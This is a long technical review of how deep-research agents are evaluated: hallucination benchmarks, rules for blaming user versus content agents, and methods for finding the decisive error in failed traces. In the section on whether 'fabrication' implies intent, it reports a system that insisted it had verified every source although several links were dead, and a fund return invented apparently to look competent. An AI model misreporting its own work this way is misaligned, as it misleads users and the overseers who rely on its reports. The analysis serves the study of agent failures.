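The claim check reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a collection of labelled claims about Wikipedia facts, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a collection of scientific claims. Zhan and colleagues chose one of the program's settings by its accuracy on FEVER, so the FEVER figure may be slightly too high. Both collections consist of standalone claims, which are probably easier to check than a sentence from the middle of an agent's notes. The judge's instructions favor a verdict of "supported" in doubtful cases, so the program may miss some fabrications.

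No standard test exists for the other parts of the method, so two annotators examined 20 runs containing about 8,800 claims and actions. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.83). In the first round, the program's output had discrepancies in 71% of the units the annotators reviewed. The researchers revised its instructions, and the share fell to 46% in the second round and about 4% in the third. They appear to have measured this improvement on the same 20 runs they used to make the revisions, so the error rate on new runs is probably higher than 4%.

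### Results for six agents

DeepHalluBench, the benchmark built on PING, has 100 questions. To choose 75 of them, Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 questions from three existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp and *Mind2Web 2*. From each benchmark, they kept the 25 questions with the highest average hallucination scores. They made each of the other 25 by changing one detail of a BrowseComp-style question so that it had no answer. In one, they changed the day a ship sank from Easter Sunday to Halloween. Because the researchers selected or altered the questions to provoke errors, the results do not show how often the agents fail in ordinary use.

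The table gives percentages, except for the noise-induced score, which runs from 0 to about 1.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise-induced score | Deviating actions | Neglected restrictions | Propagated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
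| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Grok doesn't display its plans, so the researchers couldn't score them. For the other proprietary agents, they reconstructed each run from what the web interface showed, so the reconstructions may leave out some of the agent's work. All six agents date from 2025 or earlier.

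The agents from Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen have almost the same share of bad claims, between 22% and 23%, but OpenAI's agent fabricated more and misattributed less than the other three. A developer could reduce misattribution by fixing citations, since the agent already has the right source, but would have to find new evidence for fabricated claims or remove them.

The table covers more than reports, because half the questions call for a short answer. Misattribution was more common on the open-ended questions, where agents write long reports with many citations, while fabrication was more common on the short-answer ones. A cautious agent may achieve little on the short-answer questions. Salesforce's agent answered none of the 25 answerable ones but correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable ones. Its overall accuracy of 40% was the highest of the six agents, but lower than the 50%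 an agent would have scored by refusing every question.

### How errors carry forward

A false claim in an early summary can shape later searches and end up in the report. The propagation score is below 2% for every agent, which suggests that this is rare. However, the score covers only actions, not claims that repeat or extend an earlier error. It may also be too low because, according to the paper, the judge receives the agent's earlier actions and a store of claims that passed the check, so it may miss an action based on a claim that failed.

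Zhan and colleagues also mapped links between errors, including links from one false claim to another, for the three agents that displayed enough of their work. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run. For Salesforce, more than 40% of errors came in the last third. They conclude that agents need to correct errors early. The advice is sensible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. An early error has more later steps to influence, so early errors would probably dominate even if every error were equally harmful. The program also links two false claims when the first implies the second, so it would link two claims that simply repeat the same mistake.

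*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors backward through three multi-agent systems. In these systems, searchers summarize pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For each report sentence that its citations don't support, the method first checks whether the orchestrator was faithful to its inputs and kept their citations. If so, the method checks the agent that supplied the input, and continues backward until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

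In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher agents. But Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent and found mistakes in 70.8% of the researchers' sentences and only 30.9% of the orchestrator's. One reason for the difference is that many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. Another is that the tracing works backward from the report and stops at the first faulty agent. If a researcher invents a fare and the orchestrator then drops the fare's citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

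About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, meaning that the responsible agent's inputs did not support the sentence. The rest were citation mistakes, such as relying on an uncited note or leaving out one of the sources. These results depend on the judge, GPT-5 mini, whose labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62.

Some errors passed through the whole system without any later agent making a new mistake. In one case, a searcher fabricated a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated it faithfully. Checking either of them against the material it received would find nothing wrong, but the system still failed because no page supported the claim.

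Combining documents seems to produce more errors than summarizing them one at a time. Agents that worked from a single page made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples. AI-Q's searcher, which summarizes all the pages for a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The agents use different models, which may explain part of the gap. Hirsch and colleagues also gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from single pages in place of the researchers' notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain is uncertain.

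### Is unused evidence an error?

The six agents in DeepHalluBench used much more of the evidence they found early in a run than of what they found later. Their noise-induced scores tended to rise toward the end, even when later searches returned more relevant documents. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect and suggest that agents start ignoring new evidence once their context is full of earlier findings. Upgrading Salesforce's agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 hardly changed the pattern on 20 questions, which suggests that a better model alone may not remove it.

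An agent could also have good reasons for using less of the evidence it finds late in a run. A new page may only confirm what the agent already knows, or the agent may open it to rule something out. If the agent reads about the *Petrel*'s summer charter and correctly leaves it out of the passenger figures, the passage may support no claim and count as unused in the score, just as it would if the agent had overlooked it.

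The formula does not penalize an agent for ignoring low-ranked evidence if it also ignores everything ranked below it. But the ranking reflects how closely a passage matches the request, not whether it adds anything new. Even among the most relevant quarter of clusters, the agents left 74% of the large ones and 84% of the small ones unused. If each unused cluster were an error, nearly every report would have many omissions.

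Zhan and colleagues interpret the gap between large and small clusters as a "homogeneity bias", a preference for information that many passages repeat. The bias may be real, but their comparison doesn't establish it. Although it controls for relevance, a cluster counts as used if the agent uses even one of its passages, so larger clusters have more chances to count. An agent that used each passage with a probability of 10%, regardless of content, would leave 90% of single-passage clusters unused but only 66% of four-passage clusters.

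It seems better to treat an omission as a failure only if the missing evidence would change or qualify something in the report, or answer a part of the request that the report leaves open. By that standard, omitting the seasonal jobs is an error, but omitting a third article about the same fares is not. This rule takes more judgment to apply than a penalty calculated from cluster ranks. The noise-induced score is still useful for finding runs worth a closer look.

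### Does "fabrication" imply intent?

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* attributes nearly a fifth of agents' errors to invented content. In its coverage of the paper, the technology news site The Decoder wrote that one system had claimed an exact 30.2% annual return for an investment fund over 20 years in order "to feign competence". This wording implies that the system knew the figure was made up, as the word "fabricate" does in everyday language.

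PING defines a fabrication as a claim that the recorded evidence doesn't support, regardless of intent. The label is the same whether the model correctly remembered a figure from its training, confused two funds, or produced a number that only looked plausible. The correctly remembered figure would be a much smaller problem for the user. "Unsupported claim" would be a more accurate name for what the method measures.

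Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as a trace in which the agent writes that it can't find the return and then reports one anyway. False statements about the agent's own work are also more suspicious than invented facts about the world. The Decoder describes a system that listed 24 references and insisted that it had verified every source, although several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research. The trace could show whether the agent had opened those pages. If it hadn't, the trace would contradict its statement, but the model may still have produced the assurance only because reports often contain one.

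## Dividing blame between the agent and its sources

When a user agent relies on content agents it doesn't control, a wrong answer can be the fault of either side. If the user agent wrongly reports that the *Halcyon* carried 131,000 passengers, it may have asked the statistics office's content agent for the wrong year, or that agent may have returned only the row for 2011. Zhong and colleagues used AgentWebBench to divide the blame and concluded that user agents should get better at planning and synthesizing answers, and that content agents should search more reliably and return better evidence.

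### A web of 100 closed sites

Zhong and colleagues built the benchmark from ClueWeb22-B, a collection of heavily visited web pages from 2022. They took the 100 sites with the most pages, which together hold 18,427,770 documents. Each site has its own search index and a content agent that replies to queries with a short summary and up to three documents. The user agent has a description of every site, sends queries to the ones it chooses, and then either sends more queries or answers. Each agent has at most 15 turns.

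| Task | Cases | What the user agent produces | Main score used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 354 | A ranked list of documents for a query | Recall@5, the share of target documents in the first five results |
| Web recommendation | 281 | A ranked list of pages the user may visit next, based on their browsing history | Recall@5 |
| Question answering | 53 | A short answer | Accuracy, according to an LLM judge |
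| Deep research | 331 | A report | Key point recall |

Key point recall follows the definition in *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025). A language model extracts the main points from pages that people clicked on after entering the same query, and the score is the share of those points that the agent's report covers.

The benchmark compares three ways of coordinating the search. In the first, software selects the three sites whose pages are most similar to the query, and a search tool fetches documents from them. In the second, the user agent selects the sites from their descriptions, and the same tool fetches the documents. Only the third uses content agents, which the user agent can question over several rounds. As a baseline, the user agent searches one central index of all 18.4 million documents.

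The seven models are four sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025. The commands that Zhong and colleagues published specify one model per run, so the same model appears to serve as both the user agent and the content agents.

### Results with and without content agents

Each cell gives the score with the central index, followed by the score with content agents, in percent.

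| Model | Web search, recall@5 | Question answering, accuracy | Deep research, key point recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 / 29.9 | 18.9 / 15.1 | 52.7 / 47.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.4 / 32.8 | 17.0 / 28.3 | 54.4 / 49.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.3 / 33.6 | 28.3 / 20.8 | 55.0 / 52.0 |
| Qwen3-80B | 55.1 / 40.1 | 34.0 / 37.7 | 59.1 / 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.2 / 41.2 | 24.5 / 30.2 | 66.5 / 65.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.5 / 51.7 | 35.8 / 34.0 | 61.0 / 69.4 |
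| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8 / 58.5 | 60.4 / 67.9 | 63.6 / 62.5 |

In web search, every model found fewer of the target documents through content agents. The gap was 25 percentage points for the smallest model and 5 for Gemini. A conventional search engine with no language model reached 65.3%, higher than any of the agents.

In question answering, four of the seven models did better with content agents than with the central index. Together, the seven models answered 124 of 371 questions correctly with content agents and 116 with the central index. Gemini answered 36 of its 53 questions correctly with content agents and 32 with the central index. But it also answered 36 correctly when it selected the sites itself and the plain search tool fetched the documents, so talking to content agents doesn't seem to explain the gain.

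For reports, the simplest strategy, selecting sites by similarity, gave the highest key point recall for all seven models. Content agents also narrowed the range of sources. Gemini's reports cited an average of four sites with content agents and eight with the central index, and Wikipedia received about a quarter of the citations.

Web recommendation was nearly impossible. No model ranked the correct next page among its first five results for more than five of the 281 browsing histories. One user had looked at pages about cold sores, a fantasy game and Tennessee court clerks, and the correct next page was a bug report about a logging program. Failures on this task are therefore weak evidence about the quality of an agent's planning.

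### Thinking mode and the number of requests

In thinking mode, a model reasons at length before each action. DeepSeek-V3.2 can run with this mode on or off, so researchers can compare the two settings within one model.

| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off / on | Central index | Content agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, recall@5 | 60.7% / 56.2% | 13.6% / 41.2% |
| Question answering, correct out of 53 | 8 / 13 | 9 / 16 |
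| Deep research, key point recall | 65.3% / 66.5% | 58.1% / 65.0% |

Thinking helped most in web search with content agents, where the user agent has to choose among the sites. One would expect this if planning were a weakness. However, the content agents presumably switched to thinking mode too, so part of the gain may come from them. In two Qwen models, thinking also reduced malformed requests, a more basic problem than poor planning.

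The AgentWebBench website highlights an even larger gain for Qwen3-4B, whose score for ranking search results rose from 1.0 without thinking to 26.8 with it. Here the two versions are separately trained models, so thinking may not account for the whole difference.

Zhong and colleagues also conclude that good results require enough interaction. On question answering, Gemini sent an average of 4.9 requests to 2.4 sites, while Qwen3-4B sent 2.1 requests to 1.4 sites. But the models differ in many other ways, and both had the same limit of 15 turns. On web recommendation, Qwen3-4B sent more requests than Gemini (9.9 versus 6.6) and did no better. A stronger test would vary the turn limit for one model.

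### From wrong answers to weak user agents

The argument that user agents need better planning and synthesis has four premises, although the paper does not set them out in this form.

1. Every wrong answer is the fault of either the user agent or the content agents.
2. The attribution rules identify the side at fault.
3. In question answering, the rules assign most wrong answers to the user agent.
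4. The user agent's work consists of planning and synthesis.

The third premise is based on percentages that Zhong and colleagues report for each model. These can be converted to counts because there are 53 questions. For comparison, the last column gives the user agent's share of the blame in web search.

| Model | Wrong answers | Assigned to the user agent | Assigned to the content agents | User agent's share in web search |
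|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 38 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38 | 32 | 6 | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42 | 35 | 7 | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-80B | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 | 26 | 11 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35 | 24 | 11 | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 16 | 1 | 30.7% |

Gemini has the highest share of errors assigned to the user agent (16 of 17, or 94.12%), but with so few errors, relabelling one would change the share by almost six percentage points. Across all models, the rules assign 202 of 247 wrong answers to the user agent. These wrong answers are not independent, because every model answered the same 53 questions and one badly written question can produce up to seven errors.

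The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. But a developer can't use it to decide which skill to improve, because the judge gives planning and synthesis errors the same label. The counts would be the same if all 202 errors came from planning.

The comparison between strategies is better evidence that planning matters, and it doesn't require assigning blame. When the user agent selected sites from their descriptions instead of leaving the choice to the similarity software, recall@5 in web search rose for six of the seven models, by as much as 13 points. The comparison doesn't test synthesis, so the case for better synthesis depends on the first two premises.

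### One contact moves the blame

A web search failure is blamed on the user agent if it never contacts a site that holds a target document, and on the content agents if the user agent contacts such a site even once. Under the same rule, the user agent is blamed for 49% to 63% of failures in web recommendation, depending on the model.

This rule ignores what the user agent asked, so an agent that contacts the right site with a hopeless query escapes blame. An agent also escapes blame if it receives the target document but leaves it out of its final list. An agent that sent every query to all 100 sites would never be blamed. In web search, Gemini contacted an average of 4.6 sites per query and Qwen3-4B contacted 2.6, which may partly explain why Gemini's share of the blame is only half as large. The difference may also reflect real skill, since a good plan should reach the right site.

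Two of the paper's examples show how little we can learn about content agents from the label. In the first, a user searched for "uninstall trend micro", and the target was a thread on Microsoft's support forum about completely removing the program. The forum's content agent returned three other threads about removing Trend Micro, including one on why it wouldn't uninstall completely. Under the rule, this is a failure by the content agent, but any of the three threads might have satisfied a user.

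In the second, a browsing history full of celebrities' heights led to a Quora thread asking whether the actress Zendaya is really 5'10". Zhong and colleagues write that Quora's content agent failed to retrieve this thread reliably. Yet a thread with the same title, apart from an apostrophe, ranks second in all seven sets of search results that the paper prints. The content agent kept rewording its query after the thread appeared, much like the user agents that get stuck in loops. It's unclear from the record whether the content agent ever passed the thread on, so the user agent may have received it and left it out.

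### Blame by default

For question answering, Zhong and colleagues use GPT-5-nano as an LLM judge. It receives the question, the wrong answer and the content agents' replies, but not the reference answer. It is prompted to decide whether the replies provide "substantive and logical support" for the wrong answer. If they do, the blame goes to the content agents, and otherwise to the user agent.

In the paper's description of this procedure, irrelevant evidence counts against the content agents, and faulty synthesis counts against the user agent only if that agent had adequate evidence. The prompt contains neither condition and no instruction to check whether the replies contained adequate evidence.

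In the ferry question, for example, suppose the user agent has already identified the ship and the year and asks the statistics office for the count.

| Reply from the statistics office | User agent's answer | Side the prompt blames | Actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full table | 131,000 | User agent | User agent, which misread the table |
| Nothing, although the office has the table | A guess of 400,000 | User agent | Both, because the content agent missed the table and the user agent guessed |
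| Nothing, although the office has the table | "I could not find the figure" | User agent | Content agent |
| A table with a misprint, 421,000 | 421,000 | Content agents | Neither agent, because the source is wrong |

The prompt assigns blame correctly only in the first row. When the content agent returns nothing, the user agent gets the blame whether it guesses or admits that it has no answer.

Empty results were common. With Gemini, only 25.26% of the content agents' search calls on question answering returned any documents, yet the judge assigned just one of the 17 wrong answers to them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that empty results can come from poor queries or the wrong choice of site. But the search tool ranks a site's documents by their similarity to the query, so it should return something for almost any query. Some empty results may therefore be due to technical faults.

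The 25% is an average over all 53 questions, including the 36 that Gemini answered correctly, so it doesn't show how many of the 16 errors assigned to the user agent occurred without useful evidence, though some probably did. Gemini also made its own mistakes, since about a quarter of its requests to content agents were invalid.

To make the labels more reliable, Zhong and colleagues had the judge assess each answer three times and used the majority verdict. They report that the judge's verdicts were stable, but repeating a prompt cannot correct for a condition missing from it.

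### Three of the paper's cases

The target of the web search "Dbl design" was the Instagram page of a business called DBL Design. Gemini treated "DBL" as a technical abbreviation and searched sites such as Wikipedia, ScienceDirect and GitHub for design-based learning and the diffusion boundary layer, a concept from chemistry. Its fourth and last request was about the design of fuel cells and ship hulls. It never searched Instagram, although Instagram was on its list of sites.

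The rule blames the user agent, and this seems right. The query is ambiguous, but Gemini used four rounds without treating "dbl design" as a possible name. The case also shows how easily the rule can go wrong. If Gemini had added Instagram to the list of sites for its fuel-cell query, the rule would have blamed Instagram's content agent, even though the plan would have been no better.

One question asks what the modern English word for "sister" would be if the Norse had never invaded and mixed with the Anglo-Saxons. The reference answer is "Swister". Wikipedia's content agent suggested "swester", and Britannica's suggested "swester" or "swister". Gemini consulted Merriam-Webster's agent twice, got "suster" both times, and answered "suster".

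Zhong and colleagues classify this as a content-agent failure because the evidence was conflicting and imprecise. But Gemini's answer may be better than the reference. The Middle English Dictionary's *suster* entry shows that medieval writers, including Chaucer, often used "suster". According to Wiktionary's *sister* entry, the "i" in the standard modern word comes from Old Norse, so "swister" keeps the vowel that the question asks the reader to remove. "Swister" isn't absurd, since the dictionary also lists "swistor" among the Old English forms, but the question has no verifiable answer.

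The content agents may also have created some of the conflict. They write summaries as well as retrieving documents, and an encyclopedia is unlikely to discuss how "sister" would have developed in an imaginary history. If their models worked out "swester" and "swister" themselves, the failure was partly in the content agents' own synthesis, which the paper's categories don't cover. Gemini could hardly have reported the disagreement, because it was told to give a short answer with no justification.

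The third question asks which element of his analogy of the sun Plato compares to the Form of the Good "in terms of its role in enabling knowledge". Gemini answered "The Sun", but the reference answer is "Light". Zhong and colleagues present this as an answer-synthesis error in which Gemini had the correct evidence but answered at the wrong level of detail.

The analogy appears at 508–509 of the *Republic*, in the translation by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*. Socrates calls the sun the offspring of the Good and says that it stands to sight and visible things as the Good stands to reason and the things reason grasps. The comparison has three pairs:

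| Visible world | Intelligible world |
|---|---|
| The sun | The Good |
| Light | Truth |
| Sight | Knowledge |

Just as the sun gives the light by which the eye sees, the Good gives the truth by which the mind knows. Socrates says that light and sight are like the sun, but that it is right "never to think that they are the sun", and that truth and knowledge are likewise like the Good without being the Good. His warning counts against the reference answer, so on this reading the benchmark was wrong and Gemini was right.

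The question asks what Plato compares to the Good, and the text of the comparison answers that directly. There is some case for "Light", because the question already mentions the sun and its author may have wanted a different word. Shorey also writes, in a footnote to 508d, that for Plato's ethics and politics "the light that makes things intelligible is the idea of good", and he rejects the reading of commentators who say it is truth. But Shorey is interpreting what the image means for Plato's philosophy.

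The evidence Gemini received also supported its answer. Wikipedia's content agent wrote that the analogy "compares the Sun in the visible realm to the Form of the Good". The shortened case in the paper's main text omits this sentence. Under the judge's prompt, evidence that supports a wrong answer should count against the content agents, yet the judge assigned only one of Gemini's 17 errors to them. If that was the "sister" question, as the paper's discussion implies, the judge must have assigned the Plato question to the user agent, contrary to its instructions.

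This is the paper's only example of a synthesis error, so without it Zhong and colleagues have no clear case of the failure they say user agents need to fix. Many of the other 201 errors assigned to user agents may well involve poor synthesis, but the published labels can't show it.

It is also unclear who wrote the reference answers. Zhong and colleagues took the 53 questions from what they call the short-answer subset of DeepResearchGym, but the main text of the DeepResearchGym paper describes only open-ended questions that call for reports. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of 900 research questions, reduces the risk of disputes by accepting only questions with a definitive answer, which can be a list of items. The "sister" question would probably not have qualified.

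### A rule with room for shared blame

A fairer rule would examine the question first and then both sides of the exchange.

| Check | Verdict if the check fails |
|---|---|
| The reference answer is correct, and no other answer is equally defensible | Set the case aside |
| The user agent sent a suitable query to a site that holds the necessary evidence | Planning failure by the user agent |
| The content agent returned that evidence | Retrieval failure by the content agent |
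| The user agent's answer follows from the evidence it received | Synthesis failure by the user agent |

Unless the first check fails, the person applying the rule should complete the other three, even after finding a fault. If both sides made a mistake, they share the blame, as when a content agent misses the evidence and the user agent then guesses. If the record is too incomplete to decide a check that matters, the blame is undetermined.

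The second check requires deciding whether a query was suitable. AgentWebBench gives each site a fixed index, so a researcher can enter the user agent's exact query and see whether the necessary page comes up. If it does, the query was good enough and the content agent should have found the page. If only a better-worded query finds it, much of the fault lies with the user agent, but the content agent shares some of the blame because a good one might have reworded the query itself.

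Applied to the three cases, the rule gives these results:

| Case | The paper's verdict | Verdict under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Dbl design" | User agent | User agent, for a planning failure |
| "Swister" | Content agents | Set aside, because several answers are defensible |
| Plato's sun | User agent | Set aside, because the reference answer is probably wrong |

The Zendaya example would be undetermined, since the record doesn't show what Quora's content agent finally returned.

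Setting aside the "sister" and Plato questions would leave 15 wrong answers, apparently all assigned to Gemini as the user agent, so its share of the errors would not fall. Correcting the reference answers is therefore not enough, and the larger uncertainty comes from the judge's default. Resolving it would require comparing the content agents' replies with the pages that contain the answer.

That comparison should be possible, because Zhong and colleagues kept only questions whose evidence is somewhere in the 100 sites and so presumably have a record of which pages hold it. *DR³-Eval* goes further for its report-writing tasks, manually checking that the supporting pages in each collection are necessary and sufficient to answer the request. With a list of the pages that hold the evidence, a researcher could apply the second and third checks to all 247 wrong answers on AgentWebBench, few enough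 to read by hand.

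## Finding the step that caused a failure

AgentWebBench's rules identify the component at fault, but a developer who wants to fix a failure also needs to know which step went wrong. Suppose an agent working on the ferry question first mistakes the *Petrel* for the permanent replacement. The next page mentions the summer charter, so the agent switches to the *Halcyon*. It finds that the *Halcyon*'s first crossing was in September 2011, treats 2011 as the first full year, asks the statistics office for that year only, and answers 131,000. There are four ways to describe this failure.

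| Term | What it describes | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | What is wrong with the answer | The figure covers less than four months |
| Mechanism | The behavior that led to the wrong answer | The agent dropped the word "full" |
| First error | The earliest mistake, even a harmless one | Taking the *Petrel* for the permanent replacement |
| Decisive error | The earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed | Choosing 2011 |

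A developer who fixed only the first error would still get 131,000.

### Symptoms and mechanisms

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent that answer questions about software. The first searches an index of the code. In the second, a planner delegates the exploration to a sub-agent, which returns only a condensed result. The indexed design answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the delegating design 46.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled the mechanism and the symptom of each of the 1,621 failed runs.

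The table gives the number of failures with each mechanism. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many ended without an answer.

| Mechanism | Indexed search | Delegated search | No answer, both designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand-off between planner and sub-agent broke down | 0 | 414 | 39 |
| The search never found the right code | 338 | 242 | 35 |
| The agent answered after little or no reading | 114 | 59 | 8 |
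| The agent misread the right file | 108 | 53 | 0 |
| The agent got stuck in a loop | 18 | 134 | 150 |
| Tool errors kept the agent from its evidence | 53 | 88 | 88 |

If each run had only a symptom label, a developer would see 320 cases of "no answer" and might add a limit on repeated actions, even though fewer than half of those runs were loops. The most common symptom, an answer about the wrong piece of code, made up 48% of failures in the indexed design and 42% in the delegating one, although the two designs failed through quite different mechanisms. A mechanism label alone would not show that the agent still wrote a fluent answer in 91% of the broken hand-offs, so a user would have had no warning.

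These mechanisms don't correspond exactly to planning and synthesis failures. Misreading the right file is a synthesis failure, and answering after little reading is a planning failure, but a search that never finds the code could be a planning or a retrieval failure, depending on the queries. Two of the researchers checked 400 runs by hand and agreed well on both symptoms (kappa 0.86) and mechanisms (kappa 0.78), but neither label identifies a step.

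### A formal definition of a decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. Write a run as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action $a_t$, taken by agent $i$ at step $t$, with a correct one. Keep everything before it and let the later steps change. If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the resulting run, then

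$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\big(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\big).$$

This product is 1 only when the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, and the error is then decisive. When a run has several such errors, the definition picks the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t.$$

For a single research agent, only $t$ matters.

"Correct" has to mean fixing the mistake made at that step, not supplying the right answer to the whole question. Otherwise, changing the final answer to 412,000 would repair any failed run on the ferry question. What should happen after the correction is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which could mean that an ideal agent takes over and makes no further mistakes, or that the same agent continues with its usual weaknesses. The two readings can lead to different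 verdicts, as the next cases show.

A run can contain two independent errors, each enough to make the answer wrong. Suppose the agent misreads the date of the first crossing as September 2012 and therefore asks for the 2013 figures. The reply lists passengers and vehicles, and the agent copies the number of vehicles. Correcting only the date gives the number of vehicles in 2012, and correcting only the column gives 437,000, the number of passengers in 2013. If the same agent continues after each correction, the answer is still wrong, so the formula identifies neither error as decisive. If an ideal agent takes over, correcting the date is enough, because the ideal agent also reads the right column. The formula then identifies the date error as decisive, but a developer who fixes only that error will still get a wrong answer.

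Dividing the blame makes more sense. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for interacting steps with Shapley values, which average what each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. Here, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success, so each error gets half the blame.

In the run at the start of this section, the agent made the *Petrel* mistake and later repaired it. Under the ideal-agent reading, this mistake is decisive because it is the earliest error and everything after its correction is assumed to go right. If the same agent continues after the correction, it still chooses 2011, so the mistake is not decisive. The second verdict is clearly more useful.

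*AgentRx* describes a run from Zhang and colleagues' dataset in which the labelled error did no lasting harm. The orchestrator recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one, and the run became unrecoverable only after a later hallucination about a file path. *AgentRx* therefore labels the first failure that the agent never recovers from.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a failed run might succeed on a second try. Suppose the agent would pick 2012 instead of 2011 in three tries out of ten. Correcting the harmless *Petrel* mistake and rerunning would then produce the right answer 30% of the time, and a researcher who reran it once might conclude that the mistake was decisive.

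The remedy is to compare success rates with and without the correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this for failed runs in a simulated online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They restore the run to the state before step $t$ and let the agent continue five times after the corrected action $a'$ and five times after its original action $a_t$. The score estimates

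$$\rho(t, a') = P(\text{success} \mid a' \text{ at } t) - P(\text{success} \mid a_t \text{ at } t).$$

The second term matters a great deal. When they restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Even this score doesn't always identify a single step. In one run, nine of the 13 models asked for a diagnosis rewrote an email at step 43. The run then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised successes from zero to three of five. Under the "earliest" rule, the answer is step 34, although the repair at step 43 was more reliable. An annotator who marked one of these steps as the correct answer would have counted the other as a mistake.

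### Locating the step from a trace

Most methods have a language model read the trace. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, which often require web research. The model either read the whole trace at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly split the trace in half and chose the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole trace at once worked best for naming the responsible agent (53.5%), and going step by step worked best for finding the step (14.2%). On traces with at most ten entries, reading the whole trace at once found the step less often than random guessing.

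Missing information accounts for some of these errors. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything the agent was shown. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. The paper's dataset, TraceElephant, also includes the inputs, the tool logs and a working copy of each system. A judge that could inspect individual steps found the decisive one in about 30% of runs when it had all this information, and in 17% when it lacked the inputs and the system's description.

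*AgentRx* gives the judge more help by turning tool descriptions, written policies and earlier results into checks and testing each step against them. If a shopping agent reports 11 available T-shirts, for example, one check recounts them in the tool's output. The judge receives a list of violated checks, along with a set of yes-or-no questions for each of nine failure categories. The violations can lead the judge to the wrong step, though. In one run, the orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, but the judge attributed the failure to a safety block that occurred much later.

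A behavioral abstraction replaces the raw trace with a structured summary. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which turns a run into a graph. Each node records a step's purpose, reasoning and action, and the links show which steps depend on which. AgentScope then uses separate prompts to check for ten kinds of failure, such as an action that doesn't match the purpose of the step before it. It uses a final prompt to choose the failure that best explains the outcome.

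| Dataset | Failed runs | Step the label marks | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | A mistake by the agent most responsible | Whole trace at once | 8.7% |
| | | | One step at a time | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | The point where failure becomes inevitable | Inspecting individual steps | 30.3% |
| | | | The same, plus short reruns | 33.3% |
| AgentRx | 170 | The first failure the agent never recovers from | Checks and checklist | 35.6% to 80.2% |
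| AgentErrata | 303 | An error the researchers injected | AgentScope | 28.4% to 35.0% |

The rows use different runs, labels and judges, so they are not a ranking. The AgentRx range covers four groups of tasks. The 80.2% comes from runs with a median length of three steps, where the checks and checklist made no difference. On open-ended web and file tasks, the closest match to research, the checks and checklist raised accuracy only from 32.6% to 35.6%.

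AgentScope's lead over simpler methods also depends on the model and the test. On Who&When, it beat both whole-trace and step-by-step reading with GPT-4o, but did only about as well as the better of the two with GPT-5.1. Its lead was much larger on AgentErrata, which Bi and colleagues built by injecting errors into successful runs. But those errors belong to the same ten categories that AgentScope looks for. Injection can also leave clues to where the error is. In another dataset, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found the injected error 99.7% of the time by picking the last step that contained any reasoning.

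### What the labels measure

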